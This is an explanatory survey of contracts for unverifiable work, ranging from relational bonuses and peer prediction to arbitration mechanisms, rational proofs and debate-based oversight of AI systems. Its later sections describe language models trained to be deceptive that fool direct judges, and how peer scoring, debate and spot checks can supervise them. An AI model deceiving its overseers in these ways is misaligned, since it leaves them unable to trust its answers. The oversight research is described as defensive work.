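Companies often combine pay based on formal measures with bonuses based on managers' judgement. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, workers earn piece rates, but in a typical year about half of their pay comes from a bonus based on managers' views of their cooperation, dependability and other qualities. In the 1993 working paper *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, published as an article in 1994, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy asked how a formal measure affects a firm's ability to keep informal promises to pay such bonuses.

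A better measure can make the promises less believable. In the running example, the faulty check that passes 90% of good work and 40% of bad work leaves the principal with 48 a round when she uses it alone. If she can fall back on it after breaking a promise, she loses only 64 − 48 = 16 a round instead of 34. A promise of 20 is then believable only if δ is at least 20/36, or about 0.56. With a perfect check, she would no longer need the promise, and nobody would believe it because she would lose nothing by breaking it.

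But a measure that is too poor to use alone can strengthen an informal promise. Baker and colleagues model a worker who on some days can raise the measure with little benefit to the firm, and on others does valuable work that the measure barely records. If the measure is so distorted that a contract based on it alone would lose money, the firm closes after breaking its promise. A small formal bonus still makes the continuing relationship more profitable, without improving the firm's position if it breaks the promise. The firm therefore has more to lose by cheating, and the worker can trust it to pay a larger informal bonus.

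In one example, the interest rate is 8% and a worker's success is worth 1, so the ideal informal bonus is also 1. With a nearly perfect measure, no informal bonus is believable. As the measure gets worse, the largest believable bonus rises, reaching about 0.74 when the measure becomes too poor to use alone. It then falls toward about 0.69 as the measure becomes almost useless.

### When only the principal sees the result

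If the agent cannot see the outcome, he cannot tell whether the principal has broken her promise or the task has failed. Levin found that the best contract then ends the relationship after poor performance. The principal must lose exactly as much by reporting failure as by paying the bonus.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the principal pays 20 when she reports a success. When she reports a failure, she pays nothing, but a public lottery ends the relationship with probability 7.4%. Her future gain from the relationship is worth 270, so this risk also costs her 20 and she has no reason to lie. Over time she averages 60 a round, the same as when she gives 20 to charity after every failure. Here the parties burn the value of their relationship instead. (The agent also loses by the ending, so a slightly smaller bonus would be enough.)

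Less goes to waste if the principal can replace the agent at no cost with someone equally good. She could pay a flat wage every round and dismiss him after any failure. The agent then has a reason to work, because he would lose a well-paid job if dismissed. The principal has no reason to lie, because she gains nothing from dismissing him. With δ at 0.9, a wage of about 16.2 makes him work, and she keeps 63.8. Economists call this an *efficiency wage*. Fahn and colleagues point out that it still requires some trust, because the agent works to earn future wages and a court enforces only the current one.

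### Why it can help to wait

Fuchs found that the parties waste less if the principal reviews several rounds together and says nothing in the meantime. For example, the agent might do two jobs and put up a deposit of 100, which goes to charity only if the principal reports that both failed.

| What the agent does | Chance that both jobs fail | Expected loss of deposit | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
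| Works on both | 0.04 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Works on one | 0.14 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Shirks on both | 0.49 | 49 | 0 | 49 |

The agent is willing to work on both jobs, and the expected waste is 4 in total, compared with 4 per job under separate reviews. With three jobs, the deposit would have to be 500, but the expected waste would still be 4. A penalty large enough to stop him from shirking once is more than enough to stop him from shirking repeatedly, so later jobs add no waste.

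The principal must keep her evaluations to herself until the contract ends. If she told the agent that his first job had succeeded, his deposit would be safe and he would shirk on the second. The same problem arises if he can judge his own work. Chan and Zheng (2009) found that the waste grows as the two parties' evaluations become more closely related. They also found that the principal should punish poor work late in the contract even after a good start, and that a worker who improves should earn more than one who gets worse, even if both have the same number of good evaluations.

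The method requires an agent who can lose a lot. Under strict limited liability, the principal would have to provide the 100 herself, which would leave her with 60 from the two jobs instead of 120. As in Mirrlees's example, the contract saves money by making punishments rarer and harsher. In a continuing relationship, the punishment is dismissal. Fuchs shows that reviews at longer and longer intervals can bring the parties as close to the first best as they like if they are patient enough.

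Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2022), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, object that these relational contracts depend on the principal being exactly indifferent between giving a good report and a bad one. If she privately learns that business will be slightly better than expected, the relationship is worth more to her, so she pays the bonus to protect it, however badly the agent did. If she expects business to be worse, she withholds the bonus however well he did, so in both cases his pay no longer depends on his work. They prove that no equilibrium in which the agent always works survives such small private shocks.

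In this solution, the agent occasionally shirks at random. At the end of each round, the agent reports whether he worked and, at the same time, the principal reports whether the result was good. The relationship is more likely to end if their reports conflict. Because neither can be sure what the other will report, each does strictly better by telling the truth. If the principal's observations are accurate enough and both parties are sufficiently patient, the agent works almost all the time and they waste very little. Many companies similarly ask employees to evaluate themselves in performance reviews.

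### Evidence from business and the laboratory

Businesses seem to rely heavily on informal promises. In 1963, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported that American firms often ordered goods on forms whose printed terms contradicted the supplier's, and that nobody tried to reconcile the two. A purchasing agent told him, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." Malcomson also describes a 1989 study by Banri Asanuma, in which large Japanese manufacturers rated their suppliers on past performance and let the best ones design their own parts.

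These cases are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that firms keep their promises for the sake of future business. Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria looked for better evidence in the Kenyan flower trade, where unexpected political violence changed the value of relationships. Fahn and colleagues regard this as a major advance, but warn that such a shock can also make the alternatives to a relationship less valuable. Comparing trade before and after the shock may then exaggerate what the relationship had contributed.

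In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Steffen Altmann and colleagues, some participants played firms and hired others as workers. When nobody could verify the workers' effort, firms and workers formed long-term relationships and earned substantial rents from them. Some workers also remained unemployed against their will, as efficiency-wage theory predicts. But the experiment had a known final round, so standard theory predicts that firms and workers would not cooperate even in the first round.

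Personal ties may explain part of this difference. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier studied Swiss army officers whom the army had randomly assigned to temporary platoons. In their experiments, members of the same platoon cooperated significantly more. They were also more likely to punish someone who had cheated a member of their own platoon, even though they did not know which individual they were dealing with.

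## Paying workers by comparing their reports

Some tasks produce only a judgement. A worker decides whether a picture is obscene, a student grades another student's essay, or a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. The principal pays for the judgement because she doesn't know the answer, and often nobody ever will. An expert could check the work, but there may be too much of it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on human judgements for one language model, Llama 2. Instead of having an expert check the answers, the principal can give the same question to several workers and pay each according to how his answer compares with the others.

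### Paying for an honest forecast

Many of these schemes build on a method of paying for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer to a question is yes with probability 0.8 and states a probability q. If the principal pays him 100q when the answer is yes and 100(1 − q) when it is no, he will exaggerate, because stating 0.8 earns him 68 on average and stating 1 earns him 80.

A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster for stating a probability, and his expected payment is highest when he states what he believes. For example, a rule might pay a forecaster who states a probability q of "yes" 100[1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is yes and 100[1 − q²] if it is no. If he believes the probability is 0.8, he expects 84 from stating 0.8, 80 from stating 1 and 75 from stating 0.5. In general, a forecaster who believes p but states q loses 100(q − p)² on average compared with stating p. Another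 common rule pays the logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proves that better-informed forecasters also expect higher scores. Someone who knows nothing about the question states a probability of 0.5 and gets 75. If work would make him 80% sure of the answer, he could expect 84. The gain of 9 doesn't cover an effort cost of 10, but the principal could make it do so by raising all the payments by a ninth. She still has to learn the answer before she can pay him.

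### Predicting another person's answer

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser removed this requirement by scoring forecasts of another person's report instead of forecasts of the truth. In their method, *peer prediction*, the worker gives only his answer. The principal works out what an honest person with that answer would expect someone else to report, and scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule.

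Suppose that 10% of pictures are obscene and that each worker judges a picture correctly 80% of the time. When a picture looks obscene to a worker, he should still expect another worker to disagree about 62% of the time, because most pictures are harmless. If the principal paid for agreement, he would do better to call it harmless. Under peer prediction, the principal treats the answer "obscene" as a forecast of a 38% chance that the other worker will say "obscene", and "harmless" as a forecast of a 22% chance. The worker's honest answer produces the correct forecast, so it has the highest expected score if the other worker is honest too.

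The two reports must depend on something the workers have in common. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that if the report used for scoring is unrelated to what a worker saw, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. The principal also needs to know the odds in advance. Finally, workers can score higher by not looking at all. If they all answer "harmless" every time, each scores 95 under the rule above, while honest workers average 81. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, call these last two problems the main obstacles to using the method in practice.

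Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, can be used without knowing the odds. Each person gives his own answer and forecasts how everyone else will answer. Accurate forecasts earn more, and so do answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who holds an opinion therefore expects the group to underestimate how common it is, so he expects to earn the most by reporting it. Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. A later version works for small groups, but everyone can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer.

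### Agreement that takes effort

Peer prediction and the truth serum both assume that people already have an opinion. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted to pay people for the work of forming one. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct. A worker who makes an effort, which costs him 10, is right 80% of the time, and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. If the principal could learn the correct answers, paying 10/0.3, or about 33, for each correct report would be enough to make the effort worthwhile.

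The simplest method is to pay two workers when their reports agree. If both make an effort and each is right with probability 0.8, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A worker who guesses agrees with a diligent colleague only half the time. Effort therefore raises a worker's chance of agreement by 0.18, and the payment must be at least 10/0.18, or about 56, to cover an effort cost of 10. But two workers who always say yes also agree every time. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, give a general formula for the smallest payment and concede that workers can earn more by colluding on an uninformative answer.

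Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the agreement that workers would reach without looking. The principal compares two workers' answers to a question they share. She also compares their answers to two different questions, one that only the first worker answered and one that only the second answered. Each worker gains a stake S if they agree on the shared question and loses S if they agree across the different questions. His expected payment is

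S × (agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions).

Honest workers agree across different questions half the time, so each expects a payment of (0.68 − 0.50)S = 0.18S. The stake must again be about 56. The table uses a stake of 60 and subtracts the cost of any effort.

| What both workers do | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Each keeps under plain agreement pay | Each keeps under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme |
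|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| Work and reverse every answer | 68% | 50% | 30.8 | 0.8 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays the workers more than honest effort, even if their abilities differ and they use different strategies for different questions. Reversing every answer pays the same, but the workers would all have to settle on it.

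*Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) points out that universal shirking is still an equilibrium. If everyone else tosses a coin, effort cannot help a worker agree with them, so it would cost him 10 and gain him nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy is to have a trusted person, who always answers honestly, also judge each question with a small probability. Honest effort is then essentially the only equilibrium, provided the stake is large enough. If one comparison in ten is with a trusted person who is right 80% of the time, a worker whose colleagues all guess gains only 0.018S from effort, so the stake S must exceed 556.

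The scheme can also leave a worker owing 60, if he disagrees with his colleague on the shared question but agrees with him across the others. To prevent this, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a fixed sum equal to the stake, which raises the expected payment for one judgement from about 11 to about 71. The scheme is also more expensive when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of pictures are harmless, honest workers agree only 3.4 percentage points more often on the same picture than across different ones, so the stake must rise to about 292.

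Later schemes drop the assumption that every worker is right at least half the time. They base pay on how much each worker's answers reveal about the other's, measured so that neither worker can gain by distorting his answers, whatever the other does. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proved that no such payment rule is possible with three or fewer shared questions. With four or five yes-or-no questions, only one such rule exists, apart from rescaled versions of it, and the computer scientist Yuqing Kong had already found it.

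When there are four questions, Kong's scheme splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 0 unless each worker says yes to one question and no to the other. If both do, the pair scores +1 if their answers match and −1 if they are opposite. The principal multiplies the two scores by each other and by the stake to get the payment. Workers who always say yes get nothing, but honest workers usually get nothing too. In the example, effort on all four questions costs 40, so the stake must be about 1,235. An honest worker would win it 5.6% of the time and lose it 2.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that Kong's scheme performed poorly in simulations because its scores were so noisy.

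### When graders look only at the grammar

Experiments on whether people answer honestly under such schemes have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

Gao and colleagues object that workers don't need to collude on a constant answer if they can all base their reports on something irrelevant that they see at a glance. A student grading an essay can notice its length, formatting and grammar without reading it properly. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper, graders correctly judge an essay's quality 70% of the time, its writing style 90% of the time and its length every time. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. With a stake of 60, Dasgupta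 and Ghosh's scheme would pay the graders as follows.

| What all the graders report | Agree on the same essay | Agree across different essays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 4.8 |
| Writing style | 82% | 50% | 19.2 |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 30 |

The graders earn the most for the least useful report, which also takes them the least effort. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it only compares reports and the principal doesn't know the odds in advance. She must pay the same for agreement about quality as for agreement about any other feature that follows the same pattern, and the graders may be able to see that feature without effort.

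A few trusted grades would solve the problem. Suppose a teaching assistant marks some of the essays without error, the stake is 100, and graders are again right 80% of the time at a cost of 10. On the essays the assistant has marked, the principal pays each grader according to how often their grades agree with the assistant's, minus how often the two agree across different essays. On the rest, the principal pays a fixed sum. A diligent grader then expects 30 on a marked essay, and one who reports length expects nothing. Checking one essay in three is therefore enough to cover the cost of diligent grading.

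If the principal replaces the fixed sum with peer comparison, graders who all report length expect 50 for each unchecked essay, while honest graders expect 18. She then has to check about 68% of the essays before honest work pays better than reporting length. Gao and colleagues proved that peer comparison never reduces the number of checks needed in any scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing the odds. Wright and Leyton-Brown had also helped introduce a grading system based on spot checks alone, which worked well over three years of a large class. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the required scale.

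### Measuring comparisons in spot checks

Xu and colleagues dispute the general conclusion that peer comparison makes things worse. Gao and colleagues held the payments fixed, but a principal who raises them can check less often. They also assumed that all graders who make no effort see the same thing. To compare the methods in other settings, Xu and colleagues define a scheme's *spot-check equivalence* as the share of answers the principal would have to check against the truth to motivate workers equally well. A scheme with an equivalence of 0.5 motivates workers as well as checking half of their answers would.

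In one simulation, 50 workers each judged 50 of 500 questions, with five workers to a question and error rates from a real crowdsourcing project. Each worker's pay depended on how many colleagues he outscored. Scoring workers by plain agreement sustained moderate effort better than checking 60% of the answers. A version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for questions with more than two answers did slightly worse than checking 50%. All the peer schemes did badly when effort was low, because a careless colleague's answers are a poor standard of comparison.

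These figures assume that workers honestly report whatever they have seen and share no signals that take little effort to observe. Plain agreement does well in the simulation partly because nobody exploits it. Xu and colleagues accept that such low-effort signals are a serious problem in practice. For example, people comparing chatbot answers can judge which one sounds authoritative more easily than which one is true.

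Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper proposes a way to pay workers more for judgements that take more expertise. Most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa. An expert knows that it is Maine, but also knows that most people will say Florida. The principal can therefore ask careful workers for both their own answer and the answer a careless person would give, and pay more for the information that only the careful answer contains. In essay grading, she might ask for one grade based on quality and another based on grammar. She must either know in advance which judgements take more expertise or collect enough answers to work it out.

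### Making effort the only rational choice

Even without easily obtained signals, each worker's effort may depend on whether he expects his colleagues to work. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for contracts that leave workers no doubt that their colleagues will work. Their principal might be a lead engineer who understands one part of a system and assigns other parts to her staff. Anyone who works on a part learns its condition, and related parts are likely to be in the same condition.

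Suppose neighboring parts match 80% of the time. Agent 1 works on the part next to the principal's, and agent 2 works on the next one along, which matches the principal's part 68% of the time. Work costs each agent 10, and an agent who shirks matches any other report half the time. If the principal compares each agent's report with what she knows herself, she must pay agent 1 a bonus of 33.3 for a match and agent 2 a bonus of 55.6. The expected payments are 26.7 and 37.8.

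Comparing agent 2 with agent 1 instead lowers agent 2's bonus to 33.3 and the principal's expected total payment from 64.4 to 53.3. With slightly larger bonuses, agent 1 will work whatever he thinks agent 2 will do. Agent 2 can infer this, so he will work too. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that such a chain, in which each agent's report helps determine the next agent's pay, is the cheapest arrangement that makes effort the only rational outcome.

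A still cheaper contract pays agent 1 only if all three reports match. Agent 2's report is additional evidence of agent 1's effort, so by the informativeness principle the contract should use it, and the expected total falls to 48. But the two agents' incentives now depend on each other, and both can rationally shirk. If agent 1 shirks, agent 2's report matches his half the time whether or not agent 2 works, so agent 2 shirks as well. If agent 2 shirks, work raises agent 1's expected bonus by only 5, which is less than his cost of effort.

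The chain gives the principal a reason to choose tasks close to her own expertise, where agents cost less to motivate but discover less. She can reduce this problem by keeping assignments secret. She usually gives the agents different tasks, but occasionally gives two of them the same one and promises large bonuses for matching reports. An agent then never knows whether a colleague can check his work. As shared tasks become rarer and the bonuses larger, the expected payment falls toward 20 per agent with almost no loss of information. The bonuses, like Mirrlees's punishments, have no natural limit.

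### Reviewers and language models

Peer prediction may suit academic reviewing, where nobody can say for certain which papers deserve publication. In a 2014 test at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a second round of reviewing would have changed the decision on about a quarter of the papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes that each reviewer predict a colleague's score, see a third reviewer's score and then predict again. Reviewers would earn credits for accurate predictions and for giving scores that improved another reviewer's predictions. Reviewers would use the credits to bid for reviews of their own papers.

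*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a similar scheme to language models. One model, the "expert", estimates the probability of a second model's answer before and after reading a third model's answer. The third model's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. An answer that raises the estimate from 25% to 50% scores about 0.69, and one that lowers it from 25% to 12.5% scores about −0.69.

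Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made less truthful. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and they still worked when it was more than a hundredfold.

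Qiu and colleagues also proved that honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. With a large and varied group of models, honesty remains approximately an equilibrium even if those beliefs differ. But the proof also assumes that each model's only private information is its own answer to the question, so Gao and colleagues' objection about other shared signals still applies. Models trained on much the same text may also share misconceptions, which can predict another model's answer as well as the truth can.

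## Arbitration and proof: making the outcome known to an outsider

Payments based on agreement between reports never establish whether a particular task succeeded, but other contracts sometimes can. If the principal and the agent both know the outcome, a contract can give them reasons to reveal it to a court. If the task is to compute an answer, the agent may be able to prove that the answer is correct.

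### Report, challenge, fine and test

When both parties know the outcome, a contract could have an arbitrator ask them both and punish them both if they disagree. Each would tell the truth if he expected the other to, but he would also call a success a failure if he expected the other to. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, avoided this problem by having the parties speak in turn.

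Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, used the following version. A buyer orders a good that turns out to be worth either 70 or 20 to her. She and the seller both see which, but a court cannot. They would like the price to be 35 for high quality and 10 for low quality, so that they always share the value equally. A right to refuse the good would not be enough, because at a price of 10 she would accept either quality. Their contract has three steps:

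1. The buyer reports high or low quality. If the seller accepts her report, she pays 35 or 10 and the matter ends.
2. If the seller challenges her report, she immediately pays a fine of 25 to a third party.
3. She then decides whether to buy the good at a new price, which is 75 if she reported high quality and 25 if she reported low. If she buys it, the seller gets the new price and her fine. If she refuses, he also pays a fine of 25, and the third party destroys the good.

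The table gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's.

| Quality and report | Seller accepts the report | Seller challenges, buyer buys | Seller challenges, buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, reported as high | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| High, reported as low | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| Low, reported as low | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

If the buyer honestly reports low quality, the new price is more than the good is worth. She would refuse it and the seller would lose 25, so he has no reason to challenge. If she reports high quality as low, a challenge lets her buy something worth 70 for 25, so she will accept. The seller gets 50 by challenging and only 10 by keeping quiet, so he challenges, and she ends up with 20 instead of the 35 she would get by telling the truth. She therefore reports honestly, and nobody pays a fine.

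A dishonest buyer might threaten to refuse the new offer, which would make a challenge costly for the seller. Moore and Repullo assume that the seller would ignore this threat, because carrying it out would cost the buyer 45. Game theorists call behavior *subgame perfect* if it never relies on threats that the person making them would not want to carry out.

The same idea works in the running example, even though the agent cannot pay a fine. Suppose the principal owes him 21 after a success and 1 after a failure. If she reports a failure and he challenges her, she pays a fine of 20 and can buy the result for 5. If she buys it, he gets both the fine and the price, 25 in total. If she refuses, he gets nothing and a third party destroys the result. Denying a success would leave her with 75 instead of 79, and challenging a real failure would cost him 1, so both are honest. She keeps an average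 of 63, compared with 64 when a court can verify success. As with a simple right to refuse, she must be able to give up the result.

### If unverifiable outcomes don't matter

Moore and Repullo proved that three steps are enough to carry out almost any rule the parties might want, as long as they can pay each other. Their general contracts are much more complicated than the example and sometimes require the parties to move at the same time.

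In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used this result to challenge a large part of economics. As Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) explain in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, economists had used outcomes that the parties can see but not prove to explain why firms own their suppliers, when governments should privatize services, and why employers rely on informal promises. If a contract can get the parties to reveal such outcomes, it need not matter that a court cannot see them, and these explanations lose their basis.

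Yet hardly anyone seems to write such contracts. Maskin himself asked in 2002 "why the market for institutions has not stepped into the breach."

### When each party might be mistaken

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors offered one answer in 2012. Suppose that the buyer and the seller are always honest and that each judges the quality correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that the two possible qualities are equally common.

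Now the buyer sees low quality and reports it, and the seller challenges her. An honest seller would do this only if he had seen high quality, so one of them must be wrong, and each is equally likely to be. The good is therefore worth 45 to her on average, and she will buy it for 25. But a seller who foresees this will challenge every report of low quality, even when he agrees with it, because he will get 50 instead of 10. So they cannot both always be honest. Making mistakes rarer does not help, because even if each were wrong only one time in a thousand, the buyer would still think after a challenge that they were equally likely to be mistaken.

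The 2018 experiment tested this with 348 students in Melbourne. Each student played ten rounds in which both sides knew the quality and ten in which each side saw a signal that was wrong 5% or 10% of the time. Students had a new partner every round.

Even without errors, buyers reported high quality as low 31% of the time, and still about 25% of the time in the last four rounds. The later steps worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of these lies and only 4% of honest reports of high quality, and buyers who had lied nearly always took the new offer.

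The buyers seem to have lied because they feared being challenged even if they told the truth. A buyer who honestly reports high quality loses at least 25 if the seller challenges her, whereas a liar still gets 20 after a challenge. In a follow-up with 90 participants, Aghion and colleagues asked buyers how likely they thought each kind of challenge was.

| | What buyers believed, on average | What sellers did |
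|---|---|---|
| Challenges to honest reports of high quality | 30% | 9% |
| Challenges to lies | 59% | 85% |
| Expected payoff from honesty | 17 | 30 |
| Expected payoff from lying | 37 | 26 |

Buyers earned slightly more by reporting honestly, but most believed that lying paid better, including most of those who told the truth. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from the buyers' scruples. Buyers who lied in every round had no chance to learn that honest reports were fairly safe.

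Errors made the problem worse, as the 2012 argument suggested. Buyers lied 46% of the time when signals were wrong 5% of the time, and 52% when signals were wrong 10% of the time. An error rate of 1% did about as much harm as one of 5%. In another version, sellers could not challenge reports of high quality. In the second half of those sessions, buyers lied 7% of the time without errors and 27% when signals were wrong 10% of the time. This simpler contract does not work if the seller's costs are also in question.

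Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who design their own contract would discuss how they meant to use it. Such a discussion might calm the buyers' fears, but the experiment did not allow for it.

### Revenge for a justified challenge

In the Melbourne experiment, a buyer who wanted revenge for a challenge had to give up 45 to cost the seller 75. Revenge was much cheaper in the contract that Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*.

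A seller could spend 120 to make a good worth 260, or 30 to make one worth 120. The buyer then reported the good's value, which set the price. If she reported 240 instead of 260, she saved 15 on the price. If the seller challenged her report, she could buy the good for 245. Refusing this offer cost her another 15 but cost him 745, about 50 times as much. He lost the 495 he would have received (the 245 price plus her 250 fine) and had to pay a 250 fine himself.

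Most buyers told small lies of this kind. According to the article's online appendix, they did so 54% of the time after the seller had made the better good. Sellers challenged only about a quarter of these lies. When sellers challenged small lies about either good, buyers refused the new offer in 56 of 64 cases. Sellers made the better good only 57% of the time, although the theory predicted that they always would. When the researchers later let the parties drop the contract, buyers did so 58% of the time.

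Fehr and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **A smaller fine.** With a fine of 80 and slightly lower prices, sellers challenged every lie about the better good. But 41% of buyers now reported the lowest possible value. This guaranteed them 75, whereas an honest buyer would get 90 if the seller accepted her report and lose 80 if he challenged it.
- **More training.** The researchers explained the other side's incentives and had participants practice against a computer. Small lies about the better good fell to 19%, but buyers still refused about half of the offers that followed justified challenges. The average pair earned 54.5, less than the 90 they could have earned without the contract.
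- **A fine that the seller has already paid.** In the redesigned contract, both parties report the value at the same time. If their reports differ, the seller pays his fine at once and then decides whether to challenge.

The last of these worked best. The seller has less to lose from a challenge because he has already paid his fine, and he is angry with the buyer whose lie made him pay it. Suppose the buyer has told a small lie and is certain to refuse the new offer. Under the original prices and fines, a seller would challenge her only if he was willing to give up $1.27 for each dollar she lost. Under the redesigned contract, he need only be willing to give up 52 cents. Buyers told the truth in 209 of 277 cases after the seller had made the better good, and in 95 of 122 after he had made the cheaper one. The redesign's weakness is that the two parties may settle on the same false report.

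### Paying for an answer that nobody checks

These contracts require two people who already know the outcome, but someone who pays for a long computation would have to repeat it to find out whether the answer was right. In 2012, the computer scientists Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed *rational proofs*, which use a proper scoring rule to pay for such answers, as with the forecasts described earlier.

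Suppose the principal has a logical formula with 30 true-or-false variables. She wants to know what fraction of the more than one billion possible assignments satisfy it. The agent, whom computer scientists call the prover, states a fraction q. The principal, or verifier, picks one assignment at random and tests it, which takes an instant. She then treats q as the forecast probability that this assignment satisfies the formula, and pays him using the scoring rule from the previous section.

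If the true fraction is p, a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability p. The correct answer is therefore also the best forecast of the test result, so the prover gets the highest expected payment by stating it, even though the verifier never finds out whether he was right. If p is 0.25, an honest answer earns him 81.25 on average.

The scheme gives the prover a reason to report what he knows, but very little reason to find out more. Stating 0.26 instead of 0.25 would cost him only 0.01. If he tested 10,000 random assignments instead of all one billion, he would lose about 0.002 on average. If a full count cost him 10 more than this sample, the principal would have to multiply the payments by more than 5,000 to make the full count worthwhile. She would then pay over 400,000 on average for a count that cost him little more than 10.

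The problem is worse if the prover can take on many jobs. He gets 75 every time he answers 0.5 without looking at the formula, and he could do this thousands of times while an honest prover worked on one job. Matteo Campanelli and Rosario Gennaro raised this objection in 2015 and proposed a stricter definition, under which a prover cannot earn more by giving quick wrong answers and moving on to other jobs. They found a scheme that satisfies it for some computations that need only a limited number of successive steps.

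### Reducing a large claim to a small one

A principal can avoid this weakness by catching wrong answers instead of just making them slightly less profitable. One way is to set two provers against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such *debates* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems.

Suppose two provers disagree about how many assignments satisfy the formula. The first prover states how many satisfy it when the first variable is true and how many when it is false, and the verifier checks that the two numbers add up to his total. If his total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too, and the second prover identifies one that is. The first prover then splits that number by the next variable in the same way. After 30 steps, one for each variable, they are arguing about a single assignment, and the verifier can test it herself.

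This works if either prover is truthful. If there is only one prover, nobody will tell the verifier where the error is. She could choose a half at random each time, but in the worst case her chance of following a single error to the end would be less than one in a billion.

An *interactive proof* solves this problem with a single prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires that an honest prover almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and that any prover have only a small probability of convincing her of a false one. For the formula, the prover gives a polynomial that describes how the count depends on the first variable. The verifier can evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1, so she picks a number at random from a very large range. A false polynomial can match the true one at only a few points, so a prover who starts with a false claim will almost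 certainly have to defend another false claim at the next step. The steps continue until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to check.

### Computations that include human judgement

The polynomials work because the verifier can see how every step of the computation is done. They don't work in general if some steps require asking an expert or searching a database. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. A debate can still work here, because it ends with one small question that the verifier can put to an expert.

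But an honest debater has to find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument, and the opponent may be able to hide it very well. A 2024 result by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras limits the work that the debaters and the judge must do. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, under suitable assumptions a debate can settle any computation that takes a reasonable amount of time, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the computation. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a debate in which an honest debater needs about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. This guarantee also assumes, roughly, that small errors in estimating the parts of an argument do not change its conclusion.

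Practical results are more modest. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which language models judged debates between other models. The judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than on their own.

All these debates require one truthful debater. Lijie Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi removed this requirement in 2026 for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. Guan and colleagues then found a cheaper method:

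1. The prover commits to an answer for every judgement in the computation.
2. He proves that the final result follows from these answers.
3. The verifier picks a few of the judgements at random and checks them with the expert or the database.

Suppose the result would change only if more than 1% of the judgements changed. Then if the prover's result is wrong, more than 1% of his answers must be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

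The verifier restores an AI prover to a saved state before each new question so that earlier questions can't influence its answers. In an experiment where an image classifier replaced the expert, the verifier typically needed about 76 judgements from the classifier, while the largest computation used 67 million. Checking that computation took an eighth of the time needed to repeat it, excluding one-time preparation.

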